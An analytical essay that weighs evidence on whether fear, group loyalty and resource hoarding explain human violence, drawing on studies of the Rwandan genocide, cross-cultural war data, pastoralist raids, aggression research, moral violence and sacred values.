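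In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a largely Tutsi rebel army, invaded Rwanda. On 6 April 1994 assassins killed President Juvénal Habyarimana. Over roughly the next hundred days, soldiers, militiamen and Hutu civilians killed at least 500,000 people in a campaign to exterminate the Tutsi. *A look at Rwanda's genocide helps explain why ordinary people kill*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports that in many places local authorities recruited Hutu men into groups that looted and burned their Tutsi neighbours' homes and killed everyone they found there.

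To find out why so many civilians took part, the political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons in 2002. Straus (2004) explains in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?* that he chose only sentenced prisoners who had confessed, because they had less reason to lie than people awaiting trial. In most of the prisons, he picked names at random so that officials could not choose whom he interviewed.

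Straus concludes in *The Order of Genocide* that fear and intimidation by other Hutu were the main causes of the violence. He treats ethnicity more as a background condition, and he does not count hatred or looting among the main causes, although looting was common.

The fear came from the war and the president's assassination, but fear of a rebel army gives a farmer a reason to kill the family next door only if he also believes that they belong with the rebels. According to Shaw (2007), in *Review of Straus, The Order of Genocide*, the real significance of ethnicity in Straus's account was an ideology that equated Tutsi in general with the RPF and labelled them all "the enemy". This ideology gave people who feared an army a reason to kill unarmed people, including children.

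Intimidation worked differently because the killers also murdered Hutu who belonged to the political opposition or refused to take part. A man who joined an attack might have been more afraid of the Hutu at his door than of any Tutsi. Intimidation could have persuaded a man who felt no hostility to the Tutsi, and even one who calmly worked out what would happen if he refused.

Shared categories and widespread fear were also not enough to cause the Rwandan genocide. Straus estimates that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part in attacks, or 14 to 17 per cent of Hutu men aged 18 to 54, which means more than four in five of these men did not. The violence began at different times in different regions, and Straus found that no genocide took place in Giti, a commune under government control. People had been Hutu or Tutsi for generations before 1994 without killing on this scale. The genocide also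 required a war, leaders who organised it and officials who could make people join in.

Panic does not easily explain what those leaders did. Researchers have documented assassination lists and militias that the organisers trained in advance, which looks like proactive aggression. Many local killers may have acted from fear while the people directing them acted to keep power.

### What the prisoners could tell Straus

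Straus himself lists motives among the topics prisoners were most likely to distort, along with their crimes and their relations with Tutsi before the genocide. Claiming fear or coercion makes a man look less guilty than admitting to hatred. Sentenced prisoners had little left to gain in court, but they may still have wanted to think well of themselves. The interviews therefore probably overstate fear and pressure and understate hatred, though nobody can measure by how much.

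Prisoners had less reason to lie about how many people took part in an attack. The groups they described averaged 116 people, and only one of the 210 prisoners said he had attacked alone. This is some independent evidence that social pressure mattered, but it is not conclusive, because willing killers may also go out in large groups.

A further difficulty is that the prisoners were mostly not the worst killers. Many of the leaders had died, gone into exile or were awaiting trial at the international tribunal in Tanzania, and no active soldiers were among the sentenced prisoners who had confessed. The men Straus interviewed admitted to killing an average of 0.7 people each. He shows what this could mean with a rough calculation:

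- If 180,000 ordinary civilian perpetrators killed 0.7 people each, they killed 126,000 people, or about 25 per cent of 500,000 victims.
- The other 374,000 deaths would then be the work of 20,000 soldiers, militiamen and especially zealous killers, or about 19 deaths each.

If this calculation is roughly right, the prisoners' explanations come from the kind of perpetrator responsible for only a quarter of the deaths, and the people who did most of the killing could have had quite different motives. The calculation is shaky, though, because it relies on prisoners' own reports of how many people they killed. If they actually killed an average of 1.4 people each, ordinary civilians would account for about half of the deaths.

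*Studying Perpetrators* (2017) points out that researchers on Rwanda usually reserve the word "perpetrator" for people who took part in the genocide, although RPF soldiers also killed civilians and some Tutsi civilians killed Hutu in revenge. Interviews with convicted Hutu cannot show whether fear mattered as much in those other killings, or whether revenge and military orders mattered more.

### El Fasher in 2025

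The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have been fighting Sudan's army since April 2023. In October 2025, after an 18-month siege, they captured El Fasher in Darfur and carried out massacres that contributed to that year's steep rise in one-sided killing. The UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026) concluded that during the siege the RSF deliberately imposed conditions meant to destroy non-Arab communities, particularly the Zaghawa and Fur.

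Ethnicity clearly helped determine who died, which is strong evidence of out-group hostility in the RSF's conduct. Fear is a much less convincing explanation for a siege that lasted a year and a half. The mission called the crimes part of "a planned and organised operation" (Free Malaysia Today, *UN's probe in Sudan finds 'hallmarks of genocide' in El-Fasher*, 2026). The RSF also had a military aim, since it is fighting the army for control of the country (Human Rights Watch, *UN Body Finds Hallmarks of Genocide in Darfur*, 2026). That aim could explain the siege regardless of who lived in the city, but it does not explain why RSF fighters would single out the Zaghawa after taking it.

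The mission interviewed 320 witnesses and victims and inferred intent from what the RSF did, so its evidence has the opposite weakness to Straus's. Survivors can often say whom the gunmen chose and what they shouted, but they cannot know whether a particular gunman hated his victims, wanted their property or was afraid to disobey his commander.

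## Hoarding and insecurity about resources

In everyday use, "hoarding" covers behaviors that otherwise have little in common, such as a man being unable to throw away old newspapers, a family burying grain in case of a bad harvest, and a merchant buying up all the flour in a town.

The man with the newspapers has a compulsion to keep things, whatever they are worth. He may make his house dangerous, but he takes nothing from his neighbours and has no reason to attack them. The family stores food out of prudence and would stop if it could be sure of next year's harvest. The merchant takes control of something other people need so that they must pay his price or do what he wants. He may have no attachment to flour and no expectation of running short himself.

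Removing a drive to hoard would presumably cure the man with the newspapers. It would change how the family or the merchant behaved only if the drive had motivated them, and either could have reached the same decision by calculation.

### When storing and guarding pay

Natural selection favours storing food when food comes in gluts, keeps well and is likely to feed the animal that stored it. Suppose a nut is worth 1 unit to a bird in autumn, when food is plentiful, and 5 units in February. Burying the nut benefits the bird if it has a better than 1-in-5 chance of getting the nut back, so the habit can spread even where most of the nuts are stolen or rot.

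Storing goods does not always require guarding them. A jay that buries acorns singly across a wood has no single store to defend. Acorn woodpeckers in western North America keep thousands of acorns in holes in one tree and drive intruders away from it. Guarding is worthwhile when goods lie close enough together for the owner to watch them, and when losing them would do the owner more harm than defending them.

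Goods worth guarding are usually worth stealing too. Suppose the injuries attackers expect from a raid are as bad for them as losing 5 units of food. Foragers who eat their food within a day or two may have only 1 or 2 units to take, so raiders would lose more than they gained. Raiding a farmer with 12 units in his barn would leave them 7 units better off. Cattle are even more tempting because raiders can herd them away instead of carrying them.

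### Two households

In a hypothetical example, two households each need 10 units of grain a year. Each year, a household has a 75% chance of harvesting 16 units and a 25% chance of harvesting only 4. The two households' harvests are independent, and grain never spoils. Without stored grain, each household goes hungry one year in four on average.

A cautious planner with no instinct to hoard would save the 6 spare units from a good year, because a bad harvest falls 6 units short. The table shows the long-run result for a household that relies only on its own stores.

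| Most grain the household keeps | Hungry years |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 4 |
| 6 units | 1 in 16 |
| 12 units | 1 in 52 |
| 18 units | 1 in 160 |

The store rises by 6 units after a good harvest unless it is full, and falls by 6 after a bad one unless it is empty. Good harvests are three times as likely as bad ones, so in the long run each level of the store is three times as common as the level below it. A barn with room for 12 units has three levels (0, 6 and 12), so it is empty before 1 harvest in 13 (1 + 3 + 9 = 13). A quarter of those harvests fail, which makes 1 hungry year in 52.

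Expanding storage from 12 units to 18 would prevent only about one hungry year in 77. A planner who thought this too little to justify a bigger barn would stop at 12 units, which is still more than a year's food. A neighbour might see this store as hoarding, though the planner keeps it entirely because the harvest is uncertain.

If raiders empty the barn just before the harvest one year in four, the household that keeps 12 units goes hungry about one year in 11. No amount of storage could bring that below one year in 16, because a raid leaves nothing and a quarter of the harvests that follow will fail. The planner would do better to spend on walls, hiding places or weapons than on more storage, but the neighbours may not know whether the weapons are for defence or attack.

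The household could also seize its neighbour's field. If it drove the neighbour off and farmed both fields, it would harvest 32, 20 or 8 units and need 10. It would run short only when both fields failed, one year in 16, and then by only 2 units. A calm planner might choose this if they expected to win with few losses and to get no help in a bad year.

Sharing gives much of the same safety without a fight. When one household harvests 16 units and the other 4, together they have exactly the 20 they need. Even without a store, they go hungry only when both harvests fail, which happens one year in 16. If each also puts 6 units into a common store, they go hungry one year in 160. Each household would need to keep 18 units to be that safe alone, so sharing reduces the grain they need to store by two-thirds.

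Trade can help a household with a bad harvest as much as sharing does if the household has something to offer, such as a goat or a month's work. If it has nothing to offer, or if its neighbour is the only seller and demands land in exchange for grain, trade may leave it worse off than sharing would.

Insurance works even if the neighbour's harvest fails too. If we ignore running costs, an insurer with customers in many valleys could charge each household 2 units every year and pay it 8 after a bad harvest. The household would have 14 units left in a good year (16 − 2) and exactly 10 in a bad one (4 + 8 − 2). It would need no store as long as the insurer paid.

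These arrangements fail if drought always ruins both harvests together, because the two households are then back to one hungry year in four. They would do better to share with people far away, who have different weather, but they may have less reason to trust those people. Somebody must also make the lucky household give up its surplus. An overview in Anthropology News reports that societies exposed to natural hazards and famine tend to have stricter norms. Michele Gelfand, a psychologist who worked on the research, thinks strict norms may help where people need to cooperate a great deal.

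### Disasters and war in 186 societies

If people fight to protect themselves against bad years, societies with unpredictable food supplies should have more wars. The anthropologists Carol and Melvin Ember tested this in *Resource Unpredictability, Mistrust, and War* (1992), using a standard sample of 186 mostly pre-industrial societies from around the world.

The Embers describe the method in a later article, *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* (2004). Two coders read ethnographers' reports on each society and independently rated how often it went to war, on a five-point scale. The Embers kept only ratings on which the coders had roughly agreed from the start. They also generally left out societies that an outside power, usually a colonial one, had forced to stop fighting. More than 70 per cent of the remaining societies fought every year.

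A society counted as having unpredictable scarcity if droughts, floods or pests had seriously threatened its food supply over a 25-year period. Chronic scarcity, such as a few hungry months every year, was measured separately. Mistrust meant teaching children to be wary of others, for example by telling them not to visit neighbours or warning them about witches.

The threat of disasters predicted frequent war about twice as strongly as mistrust did (standardised coefficients of 0.591 and 0.296). Together they accounted for 50 per cent of the variation in how often societies fought, and 67 per cent in societies without a state. Chronic scarcity was not a significant predictor. Societies that remembered disasters but had suffered none in the 25 years studied fought about as often as those that had suffered one.

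Ember and Ember conclude that war may come mostly from "a fear of nature" and partly from a fear of other people that results from it. On this reading, people attack to secure enough land or food before the next drought. The victors almost always took land or other resources, even when they were not short of anything at the time.

This is some of the best support for step 1 of the removal claim, since it connects fear, distrust and the gathering of resources to war across very different societies. But nobody measured how frightened people were. The Embers suggest that chronic scarcity matters less because it kills fewer people and is predictable enough to prepare for. A calm planner would also worry less about a mild, predictable shortage, so the results fit fear as an expectation at least as well as fear as an emotion.

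The Embers also cite folktales as a sign of fear. Societies with unpredictable food shortages tell more tales of unprovoked aggression, but their tales hardly mention natural disasters. The Embers suggest that disasters may be too frightening for people to face consciously. The folktales are weak evidence, because tales full of droughts would presumably have counted as a sign of fear too.

The victors might take resources they do not need just to get richer, which is also why someone with plenty of food might rob a bank. This explanation is simpler than the Embers' suggestion that people take such resources to guard against future scarcity.

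### What the old records can and cannot show

The direction of cause and effect is fairly clear for droughts and floods, because war does not change the weather, but it is much less clear for mistrust. Parents whose neighbours raid them every year have good reason to warn their children away from the next village. The Embers themselves argue that war leads societies to raise aggressive boys, rather than the other way round. Part of their evidence is that societies that others had forced to stop fighting put less effort into making boys aggressive. War could produce mistrust in the same way.

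After seeing that the relationship was not linear, the Embers also divided societies into those with some threat of disaster and those with none. This may be the right division, but choosing it after looking at the data can make the relationship seem stronger than it would be in a new sample.

The records are uneven. An ethnographer who stayed for two years had to rely on what people remembered about the previous 23 harvests. Coders then had to turn phrases such as "not uncommon" into numbers, and some reports had too little detail to rate. Comparing coders' ratings can catch careless reading but not a famine that the ethnographer never heard about.

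A comparison of about 40 cultures in eastern Africa was a partly separate test. In a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, Carol Ember said that it generally supported the link between unpredictable resources and frequent war. The results were less clear on whether societies with resource problems seized more land, goods or people, and were generally opposite in societies with and without a state. If people go to war mainly to secure supplies, societies with the least reliable supplies should take the most when they win. The comparison therefore supports the link with war better than it supports the Embers' explanation of it.

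### Injuries in Californian graves

Skeletal evidence avoids some of the problems with ethnographers' reports. *Resource scarcity drives lethal aggression among prehistoric hunter-gatherers in central California* (Allen, Bettinger and colleagues, 2016) compares almost 4,000 burials from the last 1,500 years of the region's prehistory, looking for sharp-force injuries, mostly from projectiles such as arrows, and blunt-force injuries to the skull. It groups the graves by the territories of later language groups and uses satellite data to estimate plant growth in each territory.

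Sharp-force injuries were more common in less productive territories. Productivity alone explained about 30 per cent of the variation between groups, and it was still associated with these injuries after Allen and colleagues accounted for political leadership. They found no such association for blunt-force injuries. About 94 per cent of the sharp-force injuries dated from around the time of death, compared with about 24 per cent of the blunt-force ones, so scarcity was associated with the more lethal kind of violence.

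The satellite data are modern. Allen and colleagues argue that the climate was stable enough for the ranking of territories to have stayed the same, which is reasonable but hard to check. We also cannot tell from the skeletons whether a dead man was attacking or defending himself, or whether an outsider or a relative shot him.

People on poor land may not have been hungrier than others. Allen and colleagues suggest that people in poor territories may have run short more often and raided their neighbours, or tolerated less theft because they had less to spare. But they also point out that people may have spread out until everyone ate about equally well. Groups on poor land would then have needed large territories, whose borders would have been vague, and would have known little about their neighbours. Some of the deaths could have come from misunderstandings about whose land it was, without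 hunger or a drive to hoard.

### Farmers and foragers

Scarcity is not linked to more violence in every society. McCool, Vernon and colleagues compared 53 populations worldwide in *Subsistence strategy mediates ecological drivers of human violence* (2022). Among farmers, violence was highest where land was poor and the good patches were scattered, but among foragers it was highest where land was rich and uniform.

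McCool and colleagues attribute the difference to storage and ownership. Farmers can seize stored food or good land and use it to gain status or arrange marriages. Foragers can accumulate much less, so they fight for status, allies and mates directly, and rich land gives them the spare energy to do it. The prehistoric Californians were foragers, but they stored food as private property and fit the farmers' pattern. McCool and colleagues also doubt that starvation drives much of the violence, since hunger affects everybody while most of the fighters are young men.

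Their explanation is tentative. It is also harder to test because their figures for farmers come from injured skeletons, while those for foragers and for people who mix foraging with farming come from reports of violent deaths. Some of the contrast could therefore come from the kind of record. But this would more easily explain why levels of violence differ than why the groups respond to rich land in opposite ways.

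A related study, *US homicide rates increase when resources are scarce and unequally distributed*, extends the argument to modern America. It proposes that violence may rise long before scarcity threatens anyone's survival, because people compete for social and economic standing as well as food. If so, ensuring that everyone had enough to eat would not remove every reason to fight over resources.

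### Livestock raids and insurance

Herders in Kenya and Ethiopia hold wealth in livestock, which raiders can steal, and rainfall there is erratic. *Dangerous Geography* (Adem, Ember and colleagues, 2012) reports that an earlier study of the Turkana of north-western Kenya found more livestock-related violence in dry months and drier years. Other researchers found more violence in wet periods in neighbouring Marsabit. *Rain and Raids Revisited* (Ember, Skoggard and colleagues, 2014) then examined six ethnic groups around Marsabit separately. The groups differed, but for most of them intense violence was more common in drier times.

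Some of this evidence is shaky. The Turkana figures come from news reports, which probably miss smaller raids. The reports also included no raids among the Turkana themselves, although ethnographers know that these happen.

*Weathering Conflict* (Jensen, Lopez-Rivas and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,586 herding households over 40 seasons and compared each household's reported losses to raiders with satellite measures of pasture. Both a shortage and an abundance of pasture could make raids more likely.

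| Pasture conditions | When the raids happened | Usual chance of a loss to raiders | Chance under these conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce in the dry season | Same season | 0.36% | 0.77% |
| Abundant in the dry season | Next rainy season | 0.72% | 1.57% |
| Abundant in the rainy season | Next dry season | 0.50% | 0.09% |

In a drought, herders may have to take their animals onto disputed land or steal to keep a herd alive, so raids at these times look like protection against loss. After a good dry season, the animals are healthy and can travel further, so a raid brings in more and looks more like a search for profit.

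Drought can also upset an arrangement that normally keeps the peace. *Transhumant Pastoralism, Climate Change and Conflict in Africa* (McGuirk and Nunn, 2024) describes how farmers traditionally grow crops on land in the wet season and herders graze animals there in the dry season. When the rains fail, the herders may arrive before the harvest, so both groups need the same land at the same time.

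The Embers proposed guaranteed disaster relief as a way to prevent war. Livestock insurance in Kenya and Ethiopia does this on a small scale, paying herders when satellites show that pasture has fallen below a set level. Because the insurance was introduced gradually in Kenya, Gehring and Schaudt (2023) could compare places and years with and without it. In *Insuring Peace*, they found that it strongly reduced the conflict caused by droughts.

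Jensen and colleagues used discount vouchers that the scheme had handed out at random, which makes it less likely that insured herders were already more peaceful or better off. Insurance reduced losses to raiders on average, and payouts helped most in droughts. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because some of the estimated reductions are larger than 100 per cent, which is impossible. The study also measured who lost animals rather than who stole them. Insured herders might have lost fewer because insurance let them avoid dangerous pastures.

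Even so, the two studies suggest that insurance can reduce violence over resources without changing people's nature. But when pasture was abundant in the rainy season, insured households seem to have lost more animals to raiders, perhaps because insured people were willing to take bigger risks.

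## Violence for gain, status, revenge and moral conviction

A herder whose animals are fat and whom nobody threatens may raid his neighbours because he wants more cattle. He is not frightened and may bear the neighbours no ill will. If he sells the cattle the next day and spends the money on a wedding, he is not hoarding either. People also kill over insults, to keep a wife, to avenge a brother, or because they think the victim deserves to die. If such killings are common and do not depend on fear or group loyalty, step 1 of the removal claim is false.

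### Evidence that planned aggression is a separate tendency

Proactive aggression is the obvious candidate for violence without fear. Wrangham argues that humans and chimpanzees, unlike bonobos, have a strong tendency towards proactive aggression.

In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2019), he explained that reactive and proactive aggression involve the same brain regions but differ in the wiring between them. He said in The Ecologist's *The evolution of human aggression* that in cats, some of these connections carry signals that inhibit one type of aggression during the other. Brain scans of people prone to proactive aggression point to impaired function in the amygdala, a region that helps people learn what to avoid. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if strong fear drove their attacks.

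Breeders can also produce rats with more proactive aggression and less reactive aggression, which Wrangham takes to mean that natural selection can change the two independently. Neuroscience News summarises a study of 555 pairs of twins in which both types of aggression in children appeared to be partly genetic. The children's environment affected whether they became more or less aggressive with age. The genetic result alone does not show that the two types are inherited separately, because the same genes could raise both.

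*Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (Wrangham, 2019) compares human evolution with the domestication of animals. Foxes and mink bred only for tameness also developed other traits typical of domestic animals. Human fossils show similar changes, including shorter faces and smaller teeth, from about 315,000 years ago. Fights within human groups are 100 to 1,000 times rarer than fights within groups of wild chimpanzees or bonobos, but mobile hunter-gatherers and chimpanzees die in conflicts between groups at broadly similar rates. Humans seem to have become much less likely to attack members of their own group in anger, but not much less likely to kill members of neighbouring groups.

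Wrangham thinks language made the difference because it let several weak men plot to kill a bully whom none of them could beat alone. Hot-tempered men would then have left fewer descendants. He acknowledges that estimates of when language emerged are speculative and that his hypothesis is hard to test.

The story also makes it harder to use proactive aggression as evidence against the claim that removing fear and tribalism would end violence. The plotters kill the bully because they expect him to keep beating them and taking what they have, and that expectation is a form of fear. They seem to be removing a threat, which does not fit Wrangham's own definition of proactive aggression.

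The two types also overlap, as critics of the division point out. *Maladaptive Aggression*, a review of impulsive aggression in young people, traces reactive aggression to frustration and provocation as well as to perceived threat. A man who punches a repairman because a vending machine took his money is reacting, but he isn't afraid. Fear therefore accounts for only some reactive aggression, and probably for some proactive aggression too.

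### Money, insults and jealousy

UNODC links nearly 40 per cent of homicides to crime, and many of these were presumably committed for gain. Suppose 20 customers each owe a cocaine dealer $5,000. He cannot sue them, but breaking the legs of one man who refuses to pay may protect the $95,000 the others owe. He can work this out without disliking the man or feeling afraid.

Motives in robbery are often more mixed. A robber who shoots a shopkeeper for reaching under the counter came for the money but fired because he expected a gun. The shopkeeper might have lived if the robber had not expected a gun, but the robber was only in the shop because he wanted money. Fear and gain were both necessary, so this killing supports both step 1 and a rival claim about greed.

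The criminologist Marvin Wolfgang studied police records of homicides in Philadelphia between 1948 and 1952, and attributed more than a third of them to quarrels of "relatively trivial origin", such as an insult or a shove. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson argued that these quarrels matter to the men involved because a man who backs down in front of his friends loses standing, which has historically helped men win allies and wives. They found that young, unmarried and unemployed men were heavily overrepresented among both killers and victims in Detroit's 1972 homicides. This pattern fits their theory, since such men have little status to lose and much to gain. It also fits simpler explanations, such as that young men without work or families spend more time drinking with other young men.

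Fear can still arise during a quarrel over an insult. Two men may begin by defending their pride, and minutes later one may reach for a knife because he thinks the other has one. But his fear arose from the quarrel, and he would have had nothing to fear if neither man had cared about the insult.

Anthropologists have found evidence that killing can increase reproductive success. The anthropologist Melvin Konner reports in *Violent Origins* (2015) that 40 per cent of men among the Yanomamö of highland Venezuela had committed at least one homicide, and that these men had more children than the others. If killing helped them have more children, selection could have favoured a readiness to kill. This does not show that Yanomamö men killed in order to have children or to be admired. Napoleon Chagnon, the anthropologist who collected the figures, published them in a paper about blood revenge.

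Competition over mates can also produce violence in which fear plays no obvious part. Konner describes how new male Hanuman langurs, a kind of monkey, drive out the resident males and then kill all the infants under six months old. The mothers soon become fertile again and mate with the killers. The infants threaten nobody, and the new males are not storing anything up. Natural selection has evidently produced reasons for violence besides the three named in the removal claim.

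In people, the nearest equivalent is violence to control a partner. Wilson and Daly compared killings of spouses in Canada, Chicago and New South Wales, and found that husbands were much more likely to kill wives who had separated from them than wives who still lived with them. They took this as evidence that some men treat their wives as property. A husband who kills a woman who has left him destroys any chance of getting her back, so a calm wish to keep her cannot fully explain the killing. He may want to punish her, or he may have threatened her so often that he feels he has to carry out the threat. Separation may also follow years of violence, so the higher risk may arise because wives most often leave the most dangerous husbands.

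### When people think violence is right

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai think such a husband usually believes he is in the right. In *Why are people violent?* (2014), the first chapter of their book *Virtuous Violence*, they argue that most violence is morally motivated. By this they mean that the attacker feels entitled or obliged to hurt the victim in order to create, protect, repair or end a relationship with the victim or someone else. They themselves consider most of this violence wrong.

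According to the chapter *Violence is morally motivated to regulate social relationships*, attackers use violence to make a relationship match their idea of what it ought to be. An officer who flogs a disobedient soldier is enforcing a hierarchy. A man who knocks out another man's tooth in return for his own is restoring equality. Brothers who kill their sister for an affair may believe that they are restoring the honour of the whole family.

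Fiske and Rai support this with cases from many cultures and periods, including initiations, human sacrifice, corporal punishment, torture, honour killings and genocide. In a later chapter, *How do we end violence?*, they call this "inductively assembled evidence". It is good evidence that moral motives occur in many kinds of violence, but it does little to establish that most violence is morally motivated, because a collection of examples, however varied, doesn't show how common they are.

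Fiske and Rai also use "moral" very broadly. In their chapter on rape, they write that "by our definition" many rapists act from moral motives, because they are regulating a relationship. Someone who thinks a moral motive must involve concern for fairness or for anybody's welfare would count far fewer attacks as moral. In *The prevailing wisdom*, Fiske and Rai accept that people usually have several motives at once, so a killing can be morally motivated on their account and still depend on greed or fear.

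A more serious objection is that attackers may make up their moral reasons afterwards. Psychologists use the term "moral justification" for presenting a harmful act as serving a good end, and class it as one of several ways people avoid blaming themselves. A gangster who murders a rival may later say the man was a traitor, and may even come to believe it. Fiske and Rai reject this explanation and hold that people have the moral motive when they act.

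An attacker's gains and losses can sometimes help show whether his moral reason is real or an excuse. If a man kills his daughter's rapist and then turns himself in, he has lost his freedom and gained nothing that he would want to excuse, so his moral reason is probably his real one. But if a gangster attacks a rival for treachery and takes over his territory, nobody can tell from the gangster's own account whether he would have minded the treachery if the territory had been worthless.

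Konner's story about revenge has the same problem. The Semai of Malaysia abhorred violence and usually fled from it. In the 1950s the British recruited some of them to fight Communist insurgents, who had killed relatives of several of the recruits. One veteran told the anthropologist Robert Dentan that other soldiers had stopped to take watches and money from the dead, while the Semai "only thought of killing". In 1987 Dentan and his colleague Clayton Robarchek argued that other writers had misread this account as proof of a natural bloodlust. A few old soldiers' stories are weak evidence about what moved them to kill, even though this one sounds like revenge with no thought of gain.

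### Does dehumanising people make it easier to hurt them?

People who hurt someone they think deserves it should not need to see that person as less than human. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham tested this in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (2017), using five experiments with Americans recruited online. They defined dehumanisation as failing to recognise that other people have minds, and measured it by asking participants how far someone can plan, suffer, love or hate.

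In the third experiment, 363 people imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some imagined doing it for $2 million, and others because the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. The experimenters described the stranger either only as "a man" or as John, a 29-year-old with brown eyes who was ambitious and imaginative but insecure. Participants rated their willingness to break the thumb from 1 to 7.

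| Reason for breaking the thumb | "John" | "A man" |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 3.90 | 4.64 |
| He recruits women into prostitution | 4.13 | 4.04 |

People were more willing to hurt a man for money when he was called just "a man" than when they were given his name, age and eye colour. The description made no clear difference when they were punishing him. But the difference between these two results was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), so this experiment alone does not establish that dehumanising matters more for gain than for punishment. Those details also make a person easier to picture, which might have mattered more than whether he seemed fully human.

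The other experiments had similar results. In the first, people who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more likely to approve of sweatshops and animal experiments (r = −0.39). Seeing less of a mind in murderers and enemy soldiers was unrelated to approval of executing murderers and killing soldiers in war (r = −0.01). In the second, people who saw less of a mind in Iraqi civilians approved more of drone strikes that kill civilians, but seeing less of a mind in terrorists did not go with more approval of strikes that kill terrorists.

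The fourth experiment reversed the order. People who imagined pricking a stranger's finger for $10 then rated him as less human than people who had not imagined hurting him (3.91 against 4.46 on a five-point scale). Imagining the same act as a punishment for cruelty did not lower the rating. In the fifth experiment, the stranger was asleep, which makes people see less of a mind in him. Those who imagined punishing him saw more of a mind in him than those who did not (3.60 against 2.98), perhaps because punishment seems pointless if the victim cannot understand it.

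For the claim that removing fear and tribalism would end violence, the averages in the table matter more than the differences between them. The stranger posed no danger to the participants, and the experimenters did not give him a nationality, religion or party. The participants' average willingness to break his thumb was still close to the middle of the scale for both reasons. But they faced no consequences for saying they would break a thumb for an imaginary $2 million, and many who chose a high number would probably not do it.

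Other researchers dispute the result about punishment. Bastian, Denson and Haslam found in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (2013) that people who dehumanised offenders more wanted to punish them more severely, even after the analysis controlled for moral outrage. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, combined 120 studies with 128,022 participants. Dehumanisation predicted support for violence (β = 0.30), while dislike barely predicted it once they controlled for dehumanisation (β = 0.04). Dehumanisation was most strongly related to support for violence when the targets were wartime enemies or people who had broken moral rules, where Rai and colleagues would expect the relationship to be weakest.

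Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. In many of the studies that Landry and colleagues combined, people placed a group on a drawing of human evolution that runs from an ape-like ancestor on all fours to an upright human. Someone may put terrorists near the ape to insult them while knowing that terrorists make plans and feel pain. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* supports that suspicion. Landry and colleagues surveyed people in several violent conflicts, tested whether they meant such ratings literally, and concluded that respondents often did. They also argue that believing enemies are subhuman can make killing them seem morally necessary, because such enemies could never reform.

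The two sides could both be partly right. *Why we dehumanize illegal immigrants*, a study of Americans, grouped people by the reasons they gave for their ratings on the same drawing. Those who thought immigrants deserved to suffer rated them as significantly more human than did those who thought them less than human. People can apparently support harsh treatment for either reason. All of this research concerns attitudes, though, which Landry and colleagues name as a key limitation of their own work.

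### Offers that made violence more popular

If people fight for gain or safety, a better offer should make them more willing to compromise. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* with 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All the participants opposed the proposed compromises, such as giving up land or the refugees' right to return. Some also believed that no benefit to their people could ever justify the compromise, which is what the researchers mean by a sacred value. This group made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and more than 80 per cent of the refugees.

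The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. Under the basic version in one experiment, Palestinian students would have to accept that the Jewish people have a sacred and historic right to Israel, in return for a Palestinian state. A second version added $1 billion a year from Israel for ten years. In a third, Israel would instead recognise the Palestinians' right to a state and apologise for the wrongs done to them.

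The money reduced anger and support for violent opposition among students who did not treat the issue as sacred, but increased both among those who did. The symbolic concession made the students with sacred values less angry, although not more confident that the deal would work. Settlers and refugees with sacred values responded in much the same way. Among these settlers, the symbolic concession cut the odds of intense support for violence by three-quarters. For example, if 20 per cent had intensely supported violence before, about 6 per cent would have done so afterwards.

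The added benefit was sometimes peace or safety instead of money. One version offered settlers a life of peace and prosperity "free of the threat of war or terrorism", and a similar one offered refugees freedom from the fear of Israeli violence. These offers also backfired among people with sacred values. Fear does not easily explain why an offer of safety would increase support for violence. Perhaps some participants did not believe the offer, but disbelief would better explain why it failed to help than why it made people angrier.

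The deals were hypothetical, and supporting violence in a survey is much easier than committing it. Most people who treat land as sacred never attack anybody. A later review, *What Sustains Wars*, concludes that trying to buy off committed fighters could well backfire, but accepts that calculations about power and resources may also play a large part in conflict. The experiments show that moral conviction can make people reject a profitable peace, but they don't measure how often it starts a war.

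### Whether every motive is fear or loyalty in disguise

A defender of the removal claim can reply that honour, revenge and moral anger are forms of fear or group loyalty. Where the police are two days' walk away, a herder who ignores an insult may lose his animals to thieves who think he is weak. A man who avenges his brother is loyal to his family, and he also warns others to leave the family alone. People who refuse to sell sacred land are loyal to the nation or faith that holds it sacred.

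This is often right. The herder's anger protects him from a real danger. If that danger is what matters, he should care less about insults once there are reliable police, or when nobody else has heard them. Loyalty also explains much of what Ginges and colleagues found, because the land, the city and the right to return all belonged to a people rather than to one person. Ginges and Atran say that group identity, along with sacred values, leads people to act on principle. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* cites evidence that social exclusion strengthens loyalty in people who identify strongly with their group. Tribalism explains sacred values much better than fear does.

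A motive that evolved in response to a danger may no longer depend on that danger. People probably evolved a taste for sugar because it helped their ancestors avoid starving, but someone eating a third slice of cake is not afraid of starving. Anger at cheats may likewise have protected people's ancestors, but a man can still feel it towards a cheat who is dying and will never harm anyone again, so removing his fear would not remove his anger.

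The reply becomes much weaker when it has to cover every case. A robber can be said to fear poverty, a jealous husband to fear losing his wife and a drug dealer to fear not getting his $5,000. By that reasoning, a woman who packs her son's lunch is acting from fear that he will go hungry. "Fear" then means only that someone expects things to go worse unless they act, which is true of nearly everything people do on purpose. Step 1 could no longer be false, but an agent without fear in this sense would have no goals and would be peaceful only because it would do nothing.

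The term "tribalism" can be stretched in the same way. If two brothers fight over their father's farm, someone defending the tribalism theory could say that each brother is a tribe of one. Fiske and Rai's theory is open to a similar objection, because almost any attack on someone the attacker knows will affect a relationship. With definitions this broad, an honour killing fits both theories, so counting more honour killings will not help anyone choose between them.

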